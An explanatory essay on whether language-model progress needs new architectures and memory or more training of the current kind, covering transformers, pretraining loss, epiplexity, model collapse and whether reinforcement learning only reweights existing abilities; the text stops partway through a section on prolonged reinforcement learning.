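# Whether AI progress needs new architectures and memory systems, or more training of the present kind

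## How language models are trained today, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. These models run chatbots and coding assistants, and they have improved quickly as developers gave them more data, more computing power and further stages of training. Researchers disagree about how far this can continue. Some expect more of the current training to keep adding ability, with small fixes where something is missing. Others think progress will need a different kind of network, a memory that lasts, or another way of learning. These proposals concern different parts of the system, but people on both sides tend to treat them as one.

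### Weights, tokens and attention

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives an example in which a model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability for each possible next word: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, software draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model actually works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English a token is usually close to a word, but a 12-word German title by Einstein comes to 27 tokens.

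The model produces the probabilities through a long calculation, and the adjustable numbers in that calculation are called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The weights start out random, and by the end of training they hold everything the model retains from it.

The architecture is the layout of the calculation, and since 2017 the dominant one has been the transformer. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: a small network that processes every position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined attention through three further vectors that the layer computes for each token: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token available to it,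 converts the results into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. For a whole text at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns arbitrary numbers into shares. In a language model, a mask blocks later tokens, so the prediction at each point depends only on what came before.

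Older recurrent networks carried a state of fixed size from token to token, computing each state from the previous one and the new input. A detail from a thousand tokens back had to survive a thousand updates, and the steps had to run in order. Attention connects any two positions directly and processes a whole training text in parallel, which suits modern chips. However, the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, whereas a recurrent layer's grows in proportion to length. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention needs less computation than recurrence as long as the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. The sentences they were translating were short enough, but a text of a million tokens is not, which is one reason researchers are discussing recurrent layers again.

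### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model reads text and, at every token, gives a probability to the token that really comes next. The training loss is the average penalty:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all T tokens, xₜ is the actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it. Suppose the text continues "all the fish". In the textbook's example, the model assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.77 to "the" after "all". If it then assigns 0.9 to "fish", the three penalties are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 0.40. If it assigned only 0.01 to "fish", the penalty for that word would be 4.6 and the loss would be 1.90.

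An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and Vassar College's course slides (2025) therefore teach this as self-supervised training. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is", where a good guess at the next word requires some arithmetic or some literary history.

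*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every later stage of training one such model, which the Allen Institute for AI built and released with all its data. Pretraining the version with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 45 days. The developers then produced the base model by adding a "midtraining" stage, which used 100-billion-token selections rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and a stage on long documents. Post-training took about nine more days and had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, many of which include long written-out reasoning. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it trains on tasks whose answers software can check. The whole run used up to 1,024 processors over 56 days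 and cost roughly $2.75 million at rental prices.

Unlike the earlier steps, RLVR trains the model on answers it generates itself, without showing it worked solutions. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that, in the same model family, one part of the system generates answers and another updates the weights according to how those answers scored. This makes successful answers more likely. The developers discarded problems that the model already solved too often, because these carried too little signal. Problems that the model never solves are no more useful, because there is no success to reinforce. This is why some people suspect that reinforcement learning can only strengthen abilities the model already has.

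The stages of training overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and samples of step-by-step reasoning in midtraining, so their base model had already been trained on reasoning before any reinforcement learning began. Working out what a later stage added therefore requires knowing what the earlier stages included.

### What happens after release

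A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes this as the overwhelming practice among commercial assistants. This is partly for convenience, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) also points out that benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one particular file of weights, so they become invalid if the model rewrites its weights.

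What a model learns in a conversation is held only in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it writes, including its own answer, and likens it to working memory. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, which by that page's conversion rate is about 2,500 pages. Models adapt well within the window, and given a few examples of an unfamiliar task, they often continue the pattern. But this doesn't change their weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) repeats a comparison with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Tablan (2026) notes in *Learning on the Job* that an agent that works out a difficult request today must work it out again if the same request arrives tomorrow.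 When an assistant seems to remember a user, it is usually because the surrounding software has copied saved notes into the new window.

### Five claims

The case against more of the same training contains at least five claims:

1. Training adds nothing beyond its data. A model can compress and recombine what people wrote, but it cannot end up with more than that. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors gave this view its best-known image in 2021, the "stochastic parrot".
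2. Reinforcement learning only reweights. It raises the probability of answers that the base model could already produce and creates no new ones. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued this in 2025.
3. The transformer cannot compute certain things. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of consecutive steps before each token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who both also worked on Olmo 3, proved some of the central limits.
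4. The model has no lasting memory. Ali Behrouz and colleagues, from whom the amnesia comparison comes, are prominent here.
5. Next-token prediction is the wrong learning signal. Yann LeCun, the best-known holder of this view, wants systems that learn to predict the world rather than words.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For instance, reinforcement learning might only reweight what a model can already do, even if pretraining produced abilities that no single document in the data contains. A proof that a transformer cannot finish some calculation in one pass does not rule out finishing it by writing out intermediate steps, and has no bearing on whether the training data were rich enough. Few people dispute that most released models lack lasting memory, but they disagree about how much this matters and whether fixing it requires changing the model's weights.

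The remedies also differ. A better attention layer will not help if the problem is the learning signal, and more training text will not remove a limit on consecutive steps.

### The case for general methods and more computation

The opposing view rests first on the history of the field. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, progress levels off after early gains, and a general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes it. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models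 beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later dropped hand-designed edges and features. Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computation available were fixed, because it gets much cheaper only over periods a little longer than a typical research project.

Applied to language models, the argument implies that a researcher who adds a memory or planning module because human minds appear to have one is repeating an approach that was outperformed in chess, Go, speech and vision.

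In early measurements, a language model's loss depended mainly on its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew, by about 5 per cent with each doubling in size. Changing a model's shape while holding its size fixed had little effect. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, and changing the number of attention units per layer made similarly little difference.

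Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the current form of this position in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He listed seven things that matter: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at scale, and two things related to numerical stability. The list does not include a new architecture. He said that reinforcement learning now improves with scale as pretraining did, and he expects it to broaden as pretraining did too. GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, was trained on a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly. After training on a wide sample of the internet, GPT-2 could continue a list of house sizes and prices by a rough linear regression, which nobody had taught it to do.

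The Olmo models are a more recent example. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Olmo 2 Instruct scored 0.9 per cent and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 per cent, though both have 32 billion weights. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the improvement to new data for every stage of training and to better training methods. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model because it reasons at length before answering and the older one does not, but it learned to do this through training.

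This result covers only changes to the proportions of a transformer. When Kaplan and colleagues tried LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, these matched transformers on tokens early in a text but fell behind on later ones, so the kind of network did matter. The 3 per cent difference in loss is also larger than it sounds, because on their own curve, lowering the loss by that much takes a model about one and a half times as large. They also measured loss rather than performance on tasks, and *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) cites later work in which depth had an unusually strong effect on task performance after fine-tuning.

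Sutton's essay is also narrower than its reputation. It argues against building in knowledge of a subject but leaves room for new general methods. In vision, he credits networks that keep the idea of convolution, which is an architectural choice. The transformer fits his account too, since it succeeded partly by letting researchers use more computation, and a successor could succeed for the same reason. Sutton has since become sceptical of language models, and Patel put a version of his objection to Amodei, that a system with the core of human learning would not need custom-built exercises to learn a spreadsheet program. Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that models read trillions of words and people do not, but guessed that this probably does not matter. He suggested that pretraining does some of what evolution did for the human brain, and that the finished model learns quickly within its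 context window. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether this temporary learning can replace learning that lasts.

### What counts as a new architecture

Even the transformer was only partly new. Attention was already common in 2017, nearly always used with a recurrent network, and Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent network. Proposals today change the system in four places.

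| What changes | Is the model still a transformer? | Do the weights stay fixed in use? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer | Usually | Yes | The variant that Kaplan and colleagues tested, which reuses its weights at several depths |
| The mix of layers | Partly | Yes | A hybrid of attention layers and recurrent layers |
| The software around the model | Yes | Yes | Tablan's external store of written rules |
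| The learning algorithm | Often | Not always | *In-Cell Learning*, which updates weights during use |

If "architecture" means the layers of the network, memory stores and new learning algorithms are not new architectures, and someone who believes in scale can accept both and still say that the transformer was enough. If it means the whole system, any agent that keeps notes between sessions already has a new architecture, and the sceptics are right by definition.

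Tablan adds memory without changing the model, by turning past episodes into written rules that the model can look up. *Language Models Need Sleep* addresses much the same problem with periods of "sleep" in which the model consolidates what it has taken in. If written rules prove sufficient, that would weaken the case for changing weights after release, but it would be almost no evidence about whether attention is the right layer.

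## Whether training can produce more than its data contains

The claim that a model cannot end up with more than people wrote has a theorem behind it, the data processing inequality. Suppose W is some part of the world, X is a body of data about it, and Y is anything that someone computes from X without looking at W again. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If a blurred photograph leaves four equally likely readings of a number plate, two bits are missing, and no sharpening filter can supply them. The picture may look crisper, but somebody would have to go back to the car to settle the matter.

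Similar results hold for calculations in general. A fixed calculation f cannot raise the entropy of its input (the average number of bits it takes to record an outcome), so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). It can raise Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a given string) by at most the length of the shortest program for f plus a constant c, so K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Training a model on text and having it write more text are both calculations, so by these measures neither adds anything beyond the short program that carries it out.

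The training loss seems to point the same way. If texts come from a distribution Q and the model assigns them probabilities P, the expected loss is

E[−log P(X)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the texts themselves, which no model can change. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from Q and is zero only when they match. A model therefore gets the best possible score only by exactly copying the process that produced the data. One might conclude that a model trained on human writing can at best equal human writers.

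### A network as a sum over its training examples

The most literal version of this view comes from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. A kernel machine is an older kind of model that stores training examples and answers a query by comparing it with each of them, using a similarity function called the kernel. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that if gradient descent takes very small steps, the trained network's output for a query x is

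y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and b is the output the network gave for x before training. The kernel is

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

∇y(x) lists how much a slight change in each weight would change the output for x. The dot product of two such lists is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and the integral adds this up over training. The coefficient aᵢ reflects how sensitive the loss on example i was to the model's output during training.

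Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the examples, which also changes the model's answer to x. The proof consists mostly of adding up these changes, example by example, to get the formula.

From this, Domingos described a network's weights as a superposition of its training examples. He argued that deep learning does not discover new representations of data, because gradient descent only selects among features that the architecture fixed in advance. He also thought this explained why networks often fail on inputs far from their training data.

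Calling this a kernel machine is technically questionable because an ordinary kernel machine has fixed coefficients, whereas here aᵢ and b both change with the query, as Domingos noted. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, called this dependence "difficult to interpret". However, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, largely fixed the problem for classifiers, so the objection doesn't refute the result. Their version has fixed coefficients and allows training steps of ordinary size, provided the untrained network gives the same output for every input.

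A better objection is that training itself shapes the kernel. In a conventional kernel machine, someone chooses the similarity function before training starts. In Domingos's formula, two inputs are similar if the partly trained network responds to them similarly, which depends on everything it has learned so far. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks all count as similar however far apart they are. If a network had learned to add, that ability would be part of the kernel, and the formula would still be a sum over training examples.

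Modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial, shows how much this matters. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) compares networks whose kernel stays nearly as it was before training with networks whose kernel changes. The first kind must see a constant fraction of all possible sums before it can get the rest right, which is close to looking answers up. The second kind can generalise far better, and in experiments gradient descent with a penalty on large weights eventually found such solutions. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) calls the two regimes "lazy" and "rich", and lists the initial size of the weights and the learning rate among the factors that determine which one occurs. Domingos's formula covers both regimes, so we cannot use it to tell whether a given model is comparing examples or applying a rule.

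His point about distant inputs has more support. Courtois and colleagues trained networks on a series of small tasks, and the networks did the simplest ones perfectly. On a harder task, recovering a flat shape from its outline, the network failed on shapes too different from those it had seen, and the researchers thought the theorem explained why. These were small image networks, though, and the result concerns how far networks can generalize from their training data rather than whether they learn at all.

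### Information for a learner with limited computation

The data processing inequality is a theorem, so the reply to it has to be that it uses the wrong measure of information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does, because the classical definitions assume an observer with unlimited computation, which already has every consequence of what it knows. Real learners have limited computation. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but recovering them from their product is so hard that encryption relies on it. The primes and their product carry the same information in the classical sense, but not for someone who has to do the factoring.

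Their alternative sets a limit T on running time. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within that limit, and pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits still needed to record the data once the program has made its predictions. If P* is the winning program, then:

- epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the structure in the data that a learner with budget T can extract
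- time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that stays unpredictable to that learner.

A string of alternating zeros and ones has little entropy and little epiplexity. A file of random passwords has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing in it to learn.

With these definitions, a fixed calculation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed of k bits into a long string of n bits. The string's Shannon entropy is still k, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to n for any observer limited to a feasible running time. This new information is useless because the string has almost no epiplexity. Their result for useful structure is much weaker. They prove that if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, then some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm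 of their length. (One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.) Finzi and colleagues concede that this is very little compared with what natural data seem to contain. The rest of their case depends on experiments.

### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks in their place. The quick estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss:

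|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

Zᵢ is the i-th piece of training data, Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished model. Suppose the loss starts at 10 bits per token, falls in a straight line to 4 over the first million tokens, and stays there. The area between the loss curve and its final level is then 3 million bits. If the loss made the same drop within a thousand tokens, the area would be only 3,000 bits, because there was little to learn. On pure noise the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. The final loss multiplied by the amount of data gives the time-bounded entropy. Repeating the calculation for models of various sizes shows which gives the smallest total of area and entropy within the computing budget.

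A more rigorous method trains a second model on samples from the first and adds up how far apart their predictions are at each step. It is usually two to ten times slower than the quick estimate, which is typically several times larger. The two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than any particular number of bits.

Finzi and colleagues' first test used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. The researchers trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the models quickly reached perfect predictions, and the estimates of both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress,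 so the data had maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly during training, and epiplexity was high. The three programs that generated the data are almost identical and used the same amount of computation.

An example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, answers the argument from the training loss. He has pointed out that a model has to solve the case to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. The story's author did not have to solve it, because he or she could choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards. So to match the distribution of its training data exactly, a model may need skills that nobody used to produce that data.

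To test this, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. The model had to infer the hidden cells from the result, although the program that made the data only ran the rule forwards. The loss fell to the theoretical minimum, one bit for each hidden cell. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were trying every combination and discarding those that did not fit.

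In an easier variant, the data were sequences of eight symbols in which a table of probabilities determined what came next, and the model saw only part of the table. It first learned to use the visible part. Later it learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence so far, and its loss matched the best that the two strategies could achieve together. Epiplexity was higher here than when the whole table was visible or the whole table was hidden. The program that generated these sequences contains no estimation procedure. These are toy problems, but they refute the general claim that a model can learn only what went into making its data.

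The order of the data matters as well. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but going the other way requires inferring how the game went. Putting the position first gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where there was no difference. After further training on 50,000 examples, the model that had seen the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The two models did equally well on chess puzzles.

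That mixed result fits the researchers' own caveat that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure is about, and does not guarantee success on any particular new task. They found more of it in web text than in chess games, and least in small greyscale images, where over 99 per cent of the information was random detail in the pixels. They suggest that this helps to explain why training on text transfers so widely. That may be right, but they compared only three datasets, and the measure depends partly on how the data is presented. In a separate estimate from published scaling laws, the figure for images rose considerably when the images were encoded in larger units than pixels.

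### The Game of Life and AlphaZero

Conway's Game of Life shows how simple rules can produce structure that nobody put in. It takes place on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. Its only rules are that, at each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some of the resulting patterns stay still, some blink, and some move across the grid. The best-known moving pattern, the glider, has five live cells and reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell diagonally.

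To find where a lone glider will be after 1,000 steps on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, an observer could apply the rule to every cell at each step, which takes a billion cell updates. An observer who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps can instead move the pattern 250 cells along the diagonal. This takes far less computation, but the observer has to know what a glider looks like, how fast it goes, and what happens when it hits another glider or a stationary block. None of this is written in the rule, and larger boards produce more kinds of object and more kinds of collision. The observer with less computation therefore needs a longer program, and the data have higher epiplexity for that observer.

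Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, and they expect a proof to be difficult. Instead, they offer an experiment with rule 54, which also produces moving patterns. Some models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. At small compute budgets the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose with more computation. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. This is probably because these models had learned the short rule and were simply applying it.

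A sceptic can fairly answer that the rule contained the gliders all along. In Shannon's and Kolmogorov's sense it did, so the disagreement is about what "contain" means. If data contain everything that follows from them, training adds nothing by definition. But working out what follows takes computation, and in practice it matters a great deal whether a model has done it. The gain also depends on what the learner starts with. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that a simulator's output can lose its epiplexity for a learner that has the simulator's code. The learner would also need enough computation to run that code. Computation can bring out what the data imply, but facts the data neither state nor imply, such as the characters on the unreadable number plate, have to come from somewhere else.

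DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2018, is a large-scale example of the same argument. It learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games, and became stronger than any human player. This disproves the claim that a learner can never get beyond what people have shown it. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is also a short program, but the finished network has tens of millions of weights. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in those weights came from. With unlimited computation, a short program could play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game. Since nobody can run that program, AlphaZero relies on learned judgements about positions, which are stored in its weights. The number of weights overstates how much information they contain, and Finzi and colleagues did not measure AlphaZero's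 epiplexity.

Its implications for language models are less clear. A chess program can play out any line exactly and always determine the winner, but most of what people write about offers no comparably reliable way to check whether an answer is right.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Developers already train language models on text that other models wrote, and Finzi and colleagues cite several reports that this synthetic data improves the models trained on it. But in a well-known 2024 study, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models degrade when each generation trains on the previous one's output, which they called model collapse. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in OPT-125m, a small language model, and traced it to three kinds of error: a finite sample misses parts of the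 true distribution, the model may be unable to represent that distribution, and training does not find the best fit.

A normal distribution is enough to show the effect of sampling. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from that, and so on. On average, each fit loses 1 per cent of the variance, because a sample spreads slightly less around its own mean than around the true one. After 100 generations, about 37 per cent of the original variance is left on average. Rare values disappear first. Each generation is close to the one before it, but the losses accumulate because nothing corrects them.

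Researchers disagree on what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions, some of them in conflict, and argues that public debate has turned a complicated question into an oversimplified threat. *Context Collapse* (2026) spells out several. Under one, the model's error grows without limit. Under another, the variety of its output shrinks towards zero. Under a third, more data helps less than the usual scaling law predicts, and a model that meets this definition could still be perfectly usable.

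Whether models collapse also depends heavily on whether the original data stay in the training set. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) contrasts Shumailov and colleagues, who studied training on purely self-generated data, with Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who in 2024 added synthetic data to real data and avoided collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a proof for normal distributions that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data replace the real data entirely, and argues that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output, and finds that a model can train on synthetic data alone and stay stable, as long as the model supplying that data learns only from stable sources. Collapse as Shumailov and colleagues first described it is therefore mainly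 a danger for developers who discard their human data, which they have little reason to do.

Keeping real data prevents a loss, but it doesn't explain how synthetic data could make a model better. One explanation is the kind of computation that Finzi and colleagues describe, and another is checking. Developers can use software to test generated programs or verify generated proofs, then train only on what passes. The checker adds information that wasn't in the original text, so the data processing inequality, applied to that text, no longer sets the limit. The rules of the game supplied information to AlphaZero in the same way. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data was much better for training than unverified data, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written examples.

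The theory of when this works is still at an early stage. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies linear regression, a far simpler model than a neural network, and finds that retraining on verified data can help or hurt, depending on how much synthetic data there is, how strictly the checker filters it, and how biased the checker is. *Grounded Scaling* gives a long-run bound: if the checker's judgements diverge from the truth by ε and rewards lie between 0 and C, the model's true reward is guaranteed only to be within C√(2ε) of the reward the checker reports. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the true reward could be up to 0.2 lower than reported. With repeated training the model drifts towards whatever the checker accepts, so *Grounded Scaling* describes checking as moving the collapse rather than removing it. There is much less room for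 drift with a proof checker, which makes almost no mistakes, than with a language model that grades essays.

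## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only reweights them

A checker adds information that isn't in the training text, so the limits of that text don't determine what reinforcement learning can add. Reinforcement learning may still only increase how often a model gives correct answers it could already produce.

### One step of training

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran it with 128 problems per step and had the model write eight answers to each. Software gives an answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group of eight:

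Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If two of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call such a set of answers a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 7.7 per cent chance of at least one success in eight tries. If it solves the problem 0.01 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.08 per cent, so the problem provides a training signal in about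 one of every 1,250 sets of eight tries.

### The best possible update

Let q(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to some question, and π(y) the probability after training. Many versions of reinforcement learning include a penalty for moving away from the base model, so they try to maximise

E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π‖q)

R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

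π*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of q(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. With this definition of π*, the objective can be rewritten as β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the update reweights the base model's answers by multiplying the odds of a correct one by exp(1/β). If the base model is right 1 per cent of the time, its odds are 1 to 99. When β is about 0.22, exp(1/β) is about 99, so the odds become even and the trained model is right 50 per cent of the time. An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that the probabilities of two correct solutions also keep the same ratio to each other.

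However, real models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero. Softmax gives every token some probability, so every possible text has some too, including proofs that nobody has found yet. It is therefore true of any trained model that its base model "could already" have produced its answers, and this tells us very little. (Sampling software can bring the zeros back. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues drew only from the likeliest tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, so an answer that needs a rarer token can't appear.)

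The formula also sets no limit on improvement. As the penalty shrinks, exp(1/β) grows without bound, so a correct answer that starts with any probability above zero can become nearly certain. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main training runs. In practice, training is limited by whether the model ever finds the right answer, so researchers measure what a model can find within a given number of attempts.

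### Base models that catch up

The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An average over several problems can hide large changes on individual ones. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, it falls from 96 to 51 per cent, because the base model nearly always solves both problems and the trained model usually solves only the first.

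Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models were ahead with a few attempts, and the base models caught up and usually passed them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

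| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the single-attempt score and lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than one point. After that, the model kept improving on the problems it was training on, but it gained little on new ones and lost coverage of both. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, though one, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on both sets. The evidence that training adds little coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that training necessarily reduces it.

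The same pattern holds for individual problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

With this many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also appears on programming problems, where it is hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

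Still, one of the two base-model answers they print as correct reasoning contains two addition errors. The problem is to find how many residents of a town own four kinds of object. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it gets the right answer, 73. The method was sound, but a checker based only on the final number would have rewarded the mistakes too. Wu and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning looks better when the reasoning has to be right as well as the answer.

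Pass@k can rise after other kinds of training. Yue and colleagues compared the same base model with a version trained to imitate long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and the trained version scored higher at every number of attempts. Those solutions supplied reasoning from outside the base model, which a model learning from its own samples doesn't get.

### Longer training and the ProRL models

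One reply is that these training runs were too short. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues presented ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, and claimed that it expands what a model can solve. ProRL keeps the penalty for moving away from a reference model but periodically resets the reference. The formula above suggests why resetting could matter. With exp(1/β) at 99, an answer with a starting probability of one in 10,000 rises to about 1 per cent. If the improved model then becomes the new reference, the same multiplication raises the probability to about 50 per cent.

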